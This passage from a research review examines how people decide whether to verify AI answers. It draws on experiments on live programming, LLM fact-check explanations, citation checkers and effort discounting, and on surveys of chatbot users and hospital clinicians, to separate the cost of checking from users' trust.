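It's doubtful that the detailed interface made checking easier. Participants rated their mental workload the same with both interfaces and found the detailed one significantly less usable. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since the researchers had suggested 20 minutes per task and the system responded slowly. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some because delays had kept them from engaging with the information.

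Counting edits also misses checks that find nothing wrong. One participant questioned the chatbot to verify its answers and then changed nothing, so their edit count was the same as if they had never checked.

### Showing what code does as it runs

To see what code does at each step, a programmer usually adds commands that print intermediate values, runs the code, and matches the printout to the lines. If an AI assistant offers five versions, she may have to do this five times. Live programming displays the values beside each line and updates them with every edit. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps people judge AI-generated code. Of their 17 participants, mostly students, eight had the live display and nine had an ordinary button to run the code.

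Each participant did two tasks, with ten minutes and five AI suggestions for each. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was correct. The other task was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

All six failures to judge the code were in the group without the live display. In the letter task, three people accepted wrong code. In the dog task, three ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. For either task alone, three failures among the nine people without the display and none among the eight with it could easily be chance (p = 0.206). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine failed at least once, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 3 times in 100. But nobody planned to count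 the failures that way, so this is only a hint.

Five of the eight people with the live display found the tie problem by noticing in the intermediate values that several pairs had the same count, compared with one person in the other group. In the dog task, those with the display spent 14 per cent of their time looking at the panel of suggestions, against 30 per cent for the others, and reported less effort and frustration. The groups did not differ significantly in completion time or confidence in their solutions, and participants did not rate their trust in the AI.

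The live display therefore seems to have improved the checks without shortening the session. A researcher who measured only total time might have concluded that it saved no effort. The display also shows only what the code does with the current input. The test string happened to contain a tie, and without one the values would have looked correct on every line.

Ferdowsi and colleagues review earlier studies which found that programmers skim AI code more often than they run it, because running it takes longer. O'Brien and colleagues found a slightly different pattern among scientists. Of 527 researchers who described a recent task they had used AI for, 53 per cent mentioned running the code, but only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests and 2 per cent a review by another person.

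That order fits the effort each check takes. Running a short script may take seconds, while tests have to be written and a reviewer has to spend an afternoon. Habit may also explain it, because automated testing was already uncommon among scientists before they used AI. In these accounts, researchers' confidence in their judgement was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but not reliably with the checks they described. Their confidence therefore gives little reason to assume that they checked carefully.

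### Quick checks and effective checks

Another way to save effort is to have a language model read the evidence and explain what it shows. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with showing people the evidence itself. In the study, 80 people online judged 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers, using facts from Wikipedia.

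The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. A third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and the fifth saw both the passages and the explanation.

People who read explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim and got 74 per cent right. Those who read passages took 2.53 minutes and got 73 per cent right. People with no help got 59 per cent. On these averages the explanation looks like an excellent bargain, but ChatGPT's verdict was right for only 78 per cent of the claims, and the results differ sharply between the claims it got right and the ones it got wrong:

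| Help shown | Correct judgements where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct judgements where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw no evidence. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have known which to doubt. The wrong explanations repeated the model's mistakes in reading the passages. Showing people the passages along with the explanation raised the time they spent to 2.7 minutes without significantly improving their accuracy.

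Readers who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then listing facts that supported it. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, wrote the explanations. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if they also contradict themselves less, readers will have fewer clues to the remaining mistakes.

The explanation made checking quicker but less likely to find an error. Dividing the checking time by the share of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts that readers got right gives 2.9 minutes for the explanation and 4.7 for the passages, so the explanation still looks better. However, that ratio shows only when a check is better than accepting the answer unchecked. The choice between two checks depends on whether the additional errors the slower one catches are worth the extra time. The passages took 1.5 minutes longer and gave 19 more correct judgements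 per 100 wrong verdicts. With 22 per cent of verdicts wrong, the extra time is worthwhile if a missed error takes at least about 36 minutes longer to sort out than one found in time. This calculation treats the passage readers as if they were checking ChatGPT's verdict, which they never saw, and it ignores the correct verdicts that readers rejected.

Si and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own judgements, not their trust in ChatGPT. People were highly confident even when they were wrong. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, also found that wrong labels from a language model misled people. But their participants were less confident when they made mistakes by relying on the model, so some may have followed its labels without being convinced they were right.

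Asking another AI to do the checking can also be quick but ineffective. *GhostCite* (2026) tested whether 13 models with web search could identify the genuine references in a set of 100, half of which were invalid. On average the models were right 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The best model reached 56 per cent by calling nearly everything fake, including all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

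The more elaborate checkers tested in *HALLMARK* (2026) caught 97 to 99 per cent of fake references, but wrongly flagged 43 to 48 per cent of genuine ones. Suppose 20 references in 1,000 are fake, a rate the paper treats as realistic. A checker that catches 98 per cent of fakes and flags 45 per cent of genuine references would then produce about 460 warnings, of which 20 are correct. The user would have to look up all 460 by hand, which is much of the work the tool was meant to save. The decision rule set out earlier ignores such false alarms. Some false alarms are easy to prevent. Flagging a reference whenever any one database lacked it wrongly flagged 73 per cent of genuine references, and requiring the databases to agree cut this to 5 per cent.

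### What stands in researchers' way

Experiments usually give participants the evidence. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) instead watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots of their choice for tasks they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper. Participants thought aloud while they worked for half an hour, and didn't know at first that the study was about verification.

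Participants often had to leave the chatbot to check what it had told them. Two participants followed links to missing or wrong pages. Another asked three times for sources in a new research area and got fabricated references in perfect academic style, along with the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Some references were real and had promising titles but didn't support the point, and participants had to open them to find out.

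Even with the right paper, participants sometimes struggled to find the relevant passage. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and located the passage only after dropping the word "theory". Other searches failed because the chatbot had reworded the source or because participants couldn't remember its exact wording. A link to the relevant sentence would have made searching unnecessary. One participant got a page number for a quotation from a paper she had uploaded, but the researchers saw references this precise only occasionally.

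Participants weighed the effort of checking against what they would gain. Six reported inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. One noticed that the chatbot had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4v" and ignored it because it made no difference to her. She did check where the paper's data came from, since understanding the data was the point of her task.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, such as a thesis chapter. Someone reading a record of the session would count these as skipped checks, though some would happen months later and others probably never. Nine participants said they didn't trust language models but used them because they were useful. The sample is small, and academics may feel that they ought to say this, but these participants' use of the tool would be a poor guide to their stated trust.

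Growing trust seems to have mattered as well as effort, since one participant successfully verified a quotation and then didn't check the next two. Thinking aloud reveals deliberate decisions better than habits. People mention checks they consider and reject, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues note that they couldn't observe most quick decisions not to verify.

### When sources don't lead to more checking

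A preregistered experiment with 1,417 people in Germany seems to count against the idea that people check more when checking is easier. Participants considered a search engine's AI-generated answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections. The researchers used a conjoint design, varying four features of the answers to estimate the effect of each separately: a disclaimer advising people to verify the answer, the sources it cited, whether it was true, and its topic.

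Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to verify an answer. The answer's content did affect their choices, and they were more likely to verify an answer they already doubted. Highly credible sources made them less likely to verify. The researchers suggest that such cues may discourage scrutiny.

But it isn't clear that either cue made checking easier. A disclaimer reminds people that the answer may be wrong but doesn't make it easier to check. A cited source saves a search, but the reader still has to open the page, find the passage and decide whether it supports the answer. For a question about an election, that search might take only seconds. The experiment measured people's intention to verify, not how long verifying would take, so it can't show how much effort the sources saved, if any.

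A credible source can also lead a user to stop checking even as it makes checking easier, if it lowers her doubt by more than it lowers the effort. In the earlier example, a user who puts the chance of an error at 2 per cent should do a 3-minute check, because 2 per cent is above the threshold of 1.2 per cent. Suppose a citation to a respected newspaper cuts the check to 2 minutes and her doubt to 0.5 per cent. The threshold falls to 0.8 per cent, but her doubt is now below it, so she stops checking.

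Sources do seem to help in some experiments where people complete a task. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and increased the time people spent. With sources, participants averaged 1.24 minutes when the answer was right and 1.39 when it was wrong, perhaps because they stopped to resolve conflicts between the answer and the source. Total time is a poor measure of how long one check takes, because people may make more checks, which can raise the total even if each check is quicker.

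If a tool only reduces the effort of checking and people then check more, that effort was at least part of the reason they checked so little before. Many tools do more than this. *PaperTrail*, for example, also shows users which claims lack support, and so changes what they believe. If people don't check more, the tool may have saved them no effort, or too little to matter, like the 20 per cent saving that still left one user accepting the answer unchecked. Researchers can't rule out effort as a reason until they have timed the checks with and without the tool and shown that the saving was large enough to make checking worthwhile for the people in their study.

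## Separating cost from trust in a study

Suppose a company gives its analysts two AI tools that answer questions about annual reports. The analysts check 70 per cent of tool A's answers and 30 per cent of tool B's. Tool A links each answer to the passage behind it, while tool B names only the report. The analysts might trust B more, or they might check it less because checking takes longer. A researcher can find out which by measuring the effort of checking and the analysts' doubts separately, then changing one while keeping the other the same.

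Few experiments measure everything this requires. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification and reliance. Its list includes experiments on meals, car purchases, writing from sources, misinformation and mazes, none of which measured all three.

### Timing checks and unaided work

For each question, the study needs to measure how long people take to check the AI's answer and how long they take to answer without the AI. The cost ratio is the first time divided by the second. Different people should do the checking and the answering. If checks average 4 minutes with tool A and 18 with tool B, and the questions take 20 minutes to answer without the AI, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.9.

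*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) shows how to measure the first of these times. Participants judged answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the original article, some had the three most relevant passages, and others had a language model's explanation. The researchers timed every judgement and recorded accuracy, acceptance, workload and trust separately. To calculate cost ratios, they would also need to time a group of people extracting the answers themselves.

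An overall ratio can be misleading. Suppose one question takes 1 minute to check and 10 to answer by hand, and another takes 19 to check and 20 to answer. The ratio of total checking time to total answering time is 0.67, but checking saves most of the work on the first question and almost none on the second, so it is better to report the ratio for each question too. People who give up should also stay in the data. If the researcher drops those who gave up answering by hand, that work looks faster than it is and the ratio comes out too high. Dropping abandoned checks makes the ratio too low.

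Users decide whether to check an answer before they know how long checking will take, so the researcher should also ask how long they expect it to take. If the analysts think tool B's 18-minute checks take 40 minutes, making the checks faster won't change their behavior much until they notice the difference.

Time also doesn't capture how demanding the work feels. Ten minutes of hunting through footnotes can feel harder than twenty minutes of easy reading, so *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) measured both time and effort. In its first study, 498 people each did four tasks with an optional chatbot. A hidden timer recorded how long they took, and they rated their mental effort on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. According to the paper, people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, which is another reason to record expectations as well as times.

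### Putting a price on effort

Effort ratings are hard to compare, because one person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8. Effort discounting avoids this problem by measuring how much pay a person will give up to skip a demanding task. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) introduced the method with a memory task. Participants watched a series of letters and said whether each one matched the letter a certain number of places earlier. The task is easy when that number is one and hard when it is four.

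After practising, participants chose between repeating a harder version of the task for $2 and the easiest version for $1. The offer for the easiest version then rose by 50 cents if a participant had chosen the harder one, and fell by 50 cents if she had chosen the easiest. Each later adjustment was half the size of the one before. After six choices, the offer was close to the amount that would make the two options equally attractive to her.

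On average, the 25 younger adults valued $2 for looking back four places the same as 98 cents for the easiest version, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. The 25 older adults would give up $1.60. Older adults looking back three places were about as accurate as younger adults looking back four, but they still gave up more pay. Two groups can therefore perform similarly well while one finds the work much more burdensome. In this experiment, the age groups differed in how much pay they gave up but not in their NASA-TLX ratings.

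Participants had to repeat one of their choices, picked at random, so they had a reason to choose honestly. They earned the money as long as they kept up their effort, however well they did. Otherwise, someone might have avoided the harder task just because she expected to fail and lose the pay.

Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted the method in a fifth maze study, with 76 people. Participants chose between doing a maze for 100 credits and doing it with the AI's explanation for fewer credits. The credits they gave up measured how much they valued the explanation. Half the participants compared maze sizes, and they gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones (95 per cent interval 5 to 29). The other half compared formats in medium mazes, and they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one (10 to 28).

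These results fit the earlier studies, in which the highlighted routes reduced overreliance most when they saved the most effort. But the credits measure more than effort, because participants earned them for correct answers. Suppose someone would get 80 per cent of mazes right without the route and 95 per cent with it. If each correct maze paid 100 credits without the route, she would expect to earn 80 credits per maze. With the route, she would expect to earn about the same if each correct maze paid 84. She could therefore give up 16 credits per correct maze even if the route saved her no effort.

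The paper also describes the harder option in two ways, as doing the maze alone and as seeing only the AI's suggestion, so it is unclear exactly what participants were paying to avoid. In addition, 100 credits were worth 10 cents in medium mazes but 5 cents in easy ones, though this probably didn't create the difference between maze sizes. If a route saved the same effort in both, people who thought in cents would have given up more credits in easy mazes, where each credit was worth less.

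The formula the paper prints for adjusting the offers also differs from the original method. When a participant chooses the easier option, the printed formula sets the next offer halfway between the last two. Someone who always chose the explanation would see offers of 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and 34.4 credits, and end at about 33. With the original method, the offers would keep falling and end at about 2. The formula may be a misprint, but if the software used it, the study would have understated the value of explanations to the people who liked them most.

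A researcher comparing tools A and B could use the original method to price their checks. Suppose the researcher offers an analyst 100 credits to check one of B's answers or 50 to check one of A's, then adjusts A's pay after each choice. The analyst would be indifferent if A's check paid 80. She chooses B when A's check pays 50 and 75, A when it pays 87.5 and 81.25, and B again at 78.1, after which the final adjustment brings the offer to 79.7. She therefore gives up about 20 credits to avoid the harder check. The researcher should pay her for completing the check, whether or not her verdict is right.

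### Asking how likely an answer is to be wrong

The decision rule depends on the user's estimate of the chance that this particular answer is wrong. A general trust rating doesn't provide that estimate, and neither does a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. Someone who calls an answer correct might think it has a 1 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, and those estimates can justify different decisions about checking.

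*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants whether each AI answer was correct and gave them a stake in judging it well. It defines false trust as the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. The AI was right half the time, so a participant who believed everything would score 50 per cent. With an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, the same participant would score 10 per cent. The measure is useful for comparing explanations within the study, but it depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the user's beliefs.

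Researchers can pay for honest probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their highest expected payoff when they report what they believe. One such rule gives the participant a chance of 1 − (r − w)² of winning a prize, where r is her reported chance of error and w is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If she believes the chance of error is 20 per cent and says so, she wins with probability 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96, or 84 per cent. Reporting zero would lower her chance of winning to 80 per cent, and reporting 50 per cent would lower it to 75 per cent. A chance at a fixed prize works better than a variable sum of money, because people who dislike risk might otherwise move their reports towards 50 per cent.

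The incentive to report accurately is weak when errors are rare. A participant who believes the chance of an error is 2 per cent but reports zero lowers her chance of winning by only 0.04 percentage points, which is worth less than a cent if the prize is $20. Yet the 3-minute check in the earlier example becomes worthwhile at 1.2 per cent, so the difference between zero and 2 per cent can decide whether she should check. Asking how many of 200 similar answers she expects to be wrong may help, since people find it easier to distinguish 1 from 4 than 0.5 per cent from 2 per cent.

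Participants must give their estimate after reading the answer but before checking it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use a chatbot and any websites they liked to answer six questions. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who thought it was harder were more likely to have visited websites other than AI tools. But someone who had found a different answer online would have good reason to rate the question as hard, so the check may have caused the doubt.

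If participants earn money both for an accurate estimate and for a correct final answer, they may hedge by reporting a high chance of error on an answer they plan to accept. The researcher can prevent this by paying for only one of the two, chosen at random at the end.

### Varying cost and reliability together

With these measures ready, the researcher can vary checking time and reliability independently. Each participant gets some answers that are quick to check and some that are slow, in blocks with different error rates. The researcher tells participants the error rate for each block and chooses answers to match. Assigning checking time and reliability at random prevents the longest checks from going mostly to users who trust the AI.

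Giving a single error rate for a whole block is cleaner than marking the doubtful parts of each answer, because the marks may also show people where to look, and so make checking easier as well as changing what they believe. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty. When the display showed uncertainty for relations within the answer, participants clicked links for about 20 per cent of wrong answers and 12 per cent of correct ones. There was no significant difference without an uncertainty display.

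The analysis can then relate checking to both causes at once:

log-odds of checking = a + b × cost + c × believed error chance + e × cost × believed error chance

The coefficients b and c show how strongly cost and doubt are associated with checking, and e shows whether the effect of one depends on the other. The researcher should fit the model first with the error rates participants were told, which were randomly assigned, and then with the error rates they said they believed. Reported beliefs are closer to what people act on, but people with more doubts may also differ in other ways, such as conscientiousness.

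The earlier example shows why the interaction matters. Raising the chance of error from 1 to 8 per cent made a 3-minute check worthwhile, but not a 27-minute one. A study with only long checks would find no effect of doubt on checking, even though doubt would matter a lot if checks were shorter.

A study should also record when users redo the work themselves. When checking takes a long time, a user who grows more doubtful can go from accepting answers to redoing the work while her checking rate stays at zero.

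### Dividing the gap between two tools

The researcher could add links to tool B's answers for a random half of B's users, so that their checks take 4 minutes, as they do with tool A. If those users check 65 per cent of answers, the gap between the tools shrinks from 40 percentage points to 5. The remaining 5 points could come from trust or from any other difference between the tools or their users.

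The remaining gap could also be due to chance. With 400 independent answers for each tool, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points. The data would then show that cost explains most of the original gap, but not whether trust explains any of it. The interval would be wider if the 400 answers came from a few dozen people, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

The division can also depend on which tool the researcher changes. Suppose removing the links from A lowers its rate from 70 to 45 per cent. By that comparison, cost accounts for 25 points and 15 remain. The two results can differ because A's users may have different doubts from B's, and doubt can affect the rate more at one cost than at another. Reporting both results is better than treating either as the true share.

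The researcher also needs to compare users' beliefs before and after the change. If B's users find errors by using the new links and begin to expect more of them, some of the 35 points came from reduced trust. The first few answers can help separate this effect from that of the links, because users haven't had much chance to learn from their checks.

The main patterns and their interpretations are:

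| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Cheaper checks raise the checking rate, and believed error chance stays the same | The effort of checking was keeping the rate down |
| Cheaper checks leave the rate low, and users think errors very unlikely | Users skip checks because they trust the answers |
| Cheaper checks leave the rate low, although users think errors fairly likely | Low stakes or another cause, such as habit or inability |
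| Cheaper checks raise both the checking rate and the believed error chance | Effort matters, but part of its effect may come from reduced trust |
| Stated reliability affects checking when checks are cheap but not when they are costly | Both causes matter, and costly checks hide differences in trust |
| Lower stated reliability reduces checking and increases redoing | Users skip checks because they distrust the answers |
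| Neither cost nor stated reliability affects checking | Another cause, or participants who didn't notice or believe the changes |

These interpretations assume that the change in cost was large enough to matter.

### Fact-checkers with a confident AI

A large experiment covers the reliability half of this design. In the working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements were true or false. For every statement, participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80 per cent of the statements rated 80 per cent likely were true. They told participants this and tested their understanding of it.

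Participants reported their own probability for each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20. The researchers measured effort by the time spent on each statement, clicks on the search link, and participants' reports of whether they had used outside sources.

People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave even odds. The search link was the same for every statement, which suggests that people worked less because they expected to learn less. However, statements that are easy for the AI may also be easy for people.

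A second experiment helps to separate these explanations because it showed people the AI's estimate for some statements and hid it for others. When the AI rated a statement more than 75 per cent likely to be true, seeing the estimate reduced the time people spent by about 7 seconds. When the estimate was between 25 and 75 per cent, the reduction was only 1 second and could easily have been due to chance. This is good evidence that people check less when they have reason to expect a correct answer, even if checking takes the same effort.

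The same participants made too little use of the AI's estimates. When an estimate was below about 33 per cent or above about 69 per cent, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Measuring trust by effort would therefore suggest that they trusted a confident AI, while measuring it by how far they followed the AI's advice would suggest that they trusted it too little.

Agarwal and colleagues think this happened mainly because people were overconfident in what they had found or already knew. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would raise it by 0.1. This analysis wasn't part of their registered plan and relies on assumptions about how people combine information, but the probabilities participants reported also point to overconfidence. Of the statements they called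 definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

A study of checking should therefore ask users to estimate their own chance of being wrong as well as the AI's. Participants also gave their paid estimates after any searching, so the estimates don't show what they believed when they decided whether to search. Because the experiment didn't manipulate the effort of searching, it can't show how much effort matters compared with trust.

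### A simulation with and without limited effort

*PA-User*, the simulation described earlier, varies the effort available for checking. Each of its 200 simulated users has an effort budget that shrinks with every check and partly recovers between sessions. Users verified 34.5 per cent of items with the budget and 70.2 per cent without it. Removing the part of the program that learns how far to trust different sources barely changed the rate, from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent.

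The simulation shows what follows from a model in which the researchers chose the size of the budget, the effort each check takes and how quickly users recover. It does not show that effort matters far more than trust to real people. A larger budget would have made the difference smaller. The paper also reports that users with limited effort achieved 94 per cent of the reduction in high-stakes mistakes that unlimited checking would bring, but the rates in its table give about 41 per cent.

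The program illustrates the confound. When a simulated user decides to verify an item but has too little effort left, the program has her accept it instead. Anyone who saw only her actions would count that acceptance as trust. Researchers can also use simulated users to test their analysis before collecting data. They know how much each user trusts the AI and how much effort she has, so they can check whether their statistical model recovers the right answer.

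### Other reasons for not checking

If users skip an easy check even though they think an error is fairly likely, neither trust nor the effort of checking explains it very well. The stakes may be too low. The researcher can test this by raising the bonus for correct answers. Several other causes are possible, and each would produce a different result.

Habit is one of them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a browser extension recorded the sites that participants visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited sites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Estimates from the researchers' statistical model imply that differences between people accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation the model left unexplained, and differences between questions for almost none. The number who never checked may be an underestimate, because the researchers excluded people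 who always agreed with the chatbot and finished in under five minutes.

Stable differences between people may have causes other than habit. People who said they trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit those sites, and some people may find searching more tiresome. Every question also had the same search button, so the effort of checking hardly varied, and the study couldn't show whether people would respond to a change in effort. A better test is to change the effort halfway through. If habit is the cause, people who usually check should carry on at first when checks become slow, and people who usually don't should continue to skip checks that have become quick, even when they report serious doubts. Habit should also have less influence when people use an unfamiliar tool.

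Inattentive users leave answers unchecked because checking never occurs to them. To test for this, the researcher can require some participants to click either "open the source" or "continue" after each answer, without mentioning errors. If this raises the checking rate while beliefs and checking times stay the same, inattention was probably one reason people weren't checking. Users who had already decided that a check wasn't worth the time should mostly click "continue".

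Some users can't check an answer however much time they have. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, 86.4 per cent of participants felt able to verify the answer to a simple problem, compared with 59.1 per cent for a complex one. The figures are consistent with a sample of only 22 people, and participants who felt able to verify an answer may not have been able to. A more direct test would pay people to check every answer and give them plenty of time. If they still can't tell right answers from wrong ones, making the source quicker to open won't help them, though training or an expert's advice might.

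Asking users why they skipped a check can support these tests if each question covers only one reason. A survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asks people whether they agree that fact-checking takes too much time (cost), that they are uncertain how to verify answers (inability), and that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise (trust). People may not know why they skipped a check, so their responses are weaker evidence than a change in behaviour when the researcher removes the supposed cause.

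Users may also skip a check because they expect someone else to do it. An analyst whose report goes to an editor has less to lose from a mistake than one who sends it directly to a client. To test this, the researcher can randomly assign participants to be told either that a colleague will review their work or that nobody will. If the group without a reviewer checks more, but both groups have the same beliefs about the AI, the other group was relying on the colleague. A general reminder of responsibility, like the legal one that Kupfer and colleagues used, is a weaker test because it may not change who people think will catch errors.

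Finally, people may stop checking because their checks rarely find an error. The blog post *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* argues that students who must check every answer spend effort only to find that the AI was almost always right. It compares this to extinction in psychology, where a behaviour fades once it stops being rewarded. The post offers no data, and a long run of correct answers could also reduce checking by giving students good evidence that the AI is reliable.

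Asking a user repeatedly how many answers she expects to be wrong can help separate learned trust from extinction. Suppose she starts out expecting 10 per cent to be wrong, as firmly as if she had seen one error in ten answers. After 20 thorough checks that find nothing, she should expect about 3 per cent to be wrong, the equivalent of one error in 30. If her estimate falls like this as she checks less, she is learning to trust the AI. If it stays near 10 per cent and she still stops checking, extinction is more plausible. But her estimate might also stay there because she has concluded that her checks are bad at finding errors, so the researcher should also ask how likely she thinks a check is to catch an error when there is one.

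## Reading checking rates from surveys and usage records

Most figures on how often people check AI answers come from surveys and usage logs, which don't vary the effort of checking and rarely measure it. These figures can still be informative, but a reader has to work out what else could have produced them.

### What "only sometimes" can mean

*AI chatbots* (2026), by the security company F-Secure, is a typical example. It surveyed 1,500 consumers in the United States and Britain. In April 2026, 29.9 per cent of chatbot users said they regularly checked answers, 34.6 per cent said they checked only sometimes, and 35.5 per cent said they rarely or never did. Thus 70.1 per cent did not report checking regularly, although 89.5 per cent accepted at least part of the responsibility for checking. F-Secure called this gap consistent with automation bias, which it links to output that sounds fluent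 and confident.

The figure is also consistent with users who check exactly the answers that are worth checking. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a week. Six are about things like gift ideas, two are on subjects where she would notice a wrong answer, and two are about her taxes. If she checks only the tax answers, she has checked everything she needs to, and she would truthfully say that she checks "only sometimes".

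To support a claim of automation bias, the survey would need to show which answers people left unchecked and what they stood to lose. F-Secure reports that people mostly used chatbots for searches, quick answers and learning, but that 33.9 per cent asked for personal advice on health, money or relationships. It asserts that people don't check more when a task is more sensitive. But its published figures give one checking frequency for each user, so someone who checks every medical answer and no recipes looks the same as someone who does the reverse.

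The survey would also need to show how hard the checks were. F-Secure asked what stops people from checking. The most common reason was having no reliable source to check against (37.5 per cent), followed by the answer already looking good enough (34.4 per cent), checking taking too long (19.2 per cent) and not knowing how to check (15.4 per cent). F-Secure concludes that effort and skill are not the main constraint. But checking is very hard for a user with no source, because she has to find one first. People could give several reasons, so between 37.5 and 72.1 per cent named at least one of the three obstacles: having no source, checking taking too long or not knowing how.

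The ranking of reasons depends partly on the options people saw. Another question in the same survey didn't offer the lack of a source as an answer, and its results make confidence look more important. In that question, 47.3 per cent said they don't question a response that sounds right, and only 21.8 per cent said they lacked the time or energy to check.

Finally, the survey would need to show what people did with the answers they didn't check. Only 30.9 per cent said they had relied on an answer without checking it, which seems inconsistent with the 70.1 per cent who said they checked no more than sometimes. Some people may leave answers unchecked because they never use them, or they may have understood the two questions differently. The survey also doesn't establish which answers were wrong, so it can't show that anyone relied on a wrong one.

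Some of F-Secure's results suggest that trust matters. Among people who use chatbots for many tasks, 41.4 per cent rarely or never check, compared with 25.8 per cent of those who use them only for certain kinds of tasks or for simple ones. If stakes were the main influence, people who use chatbots only for unimportant things should check least. People who limit their use may instead do so because they distrust chatbots, and check more for the same reason. But simple answers may be quicker to check, and F-Secure notes that its data can't establish a cause.

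Researchers can also turn a finding about reliance into one about trust by changing a word. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) cite a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees "rely on" AI outputs without verifying their accuracy. Later in the paper, they write that the same 66 per cent "trust" the outputs without checking them.

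In their own survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, only six expressed unrestricted trust in language models. One participant trusted the information "100%" when it was all right to be wrong, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. A chatbot doesn't become less accurate because an answer matters more, although important questions may be harder. This participant seems to count the stakes as well as the chance of an error when judging trust, so even asking people directly about trust may not separate the two.

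### Clinicians who check seven outputs in ten

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian teaching hospital. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. On average, these users estimated that they verified 70.3 per cent of outputs line by line before entering them into the record. Almost two-thirds had found an error that could have affected a patient's care.

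The researchers say they can't tell whether the remaining 30 per cent reflects complacency or experienced users saving their attention for the outputs most likely to contain errors. The figure is hard to interpret partly because it covers very different documents. About 79 per cent of the users drafted referral or discharge letters, 70 per cent discharge summaries and 63 per cent translations. A doctor who has just seen a patient might check a letter from memory in a minute, but to check the summary of a two-week stay she has to go back through the notes.

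"Line by line" is also an odd standard. By it, a doctor who compares every drug and dose with the chart but skims the rest of the letter has not verified it, while one who reads every line without opening the patient's record has. The second doctor can't see what the letter leaves out. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which the AI's versions contained more errors than the physicians', mainly because of omissions.

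An average of users' checking rates also doesn't give the share of documents checked. If nine clinicians each draft two documents a week and check both, while a tenth drafts forty and checks none, the average rate is 90 per cent, but the clinicians check only 18 of the 58 documents, or 31 per cent.

The time and effort of checking may not explain all of the unchecked outputs, because users who trusted the AI's accuracy more also verified less (rank correlation −0.31, 95 per cent interval −0.53 to −0.06). This correlation is better evidence about trust than the 70 per cent figure, because it compares users with different levels of trust. But it doesn't show that trust reduced checking, because checking less can also increase trust, and the survey didn't measure how long checks took.

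Users who had encountered a clinically relevant error verified 74 per cent of outputs, compared with 64 per cent for those who had not. The researchers suggest that errors make people more careful, but people who check more also find more errors.

### How uneven costs can hide a link

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no link between trust and checking among 153 chatbot users, most of them students and most in computing or engineering. Participants rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale, "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation between the ratings was 0.01 (95 per cent interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, that people keep up whether or not they trust the chatbot.

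The result is less secure than the interval suggests. Five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Someone who chooses 4 every time reports both high trust and frequent checking, which pushes the correlation up. Without these five, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That interval overlaps the one from the clinicians' survey, so the two surveys may not disagree.

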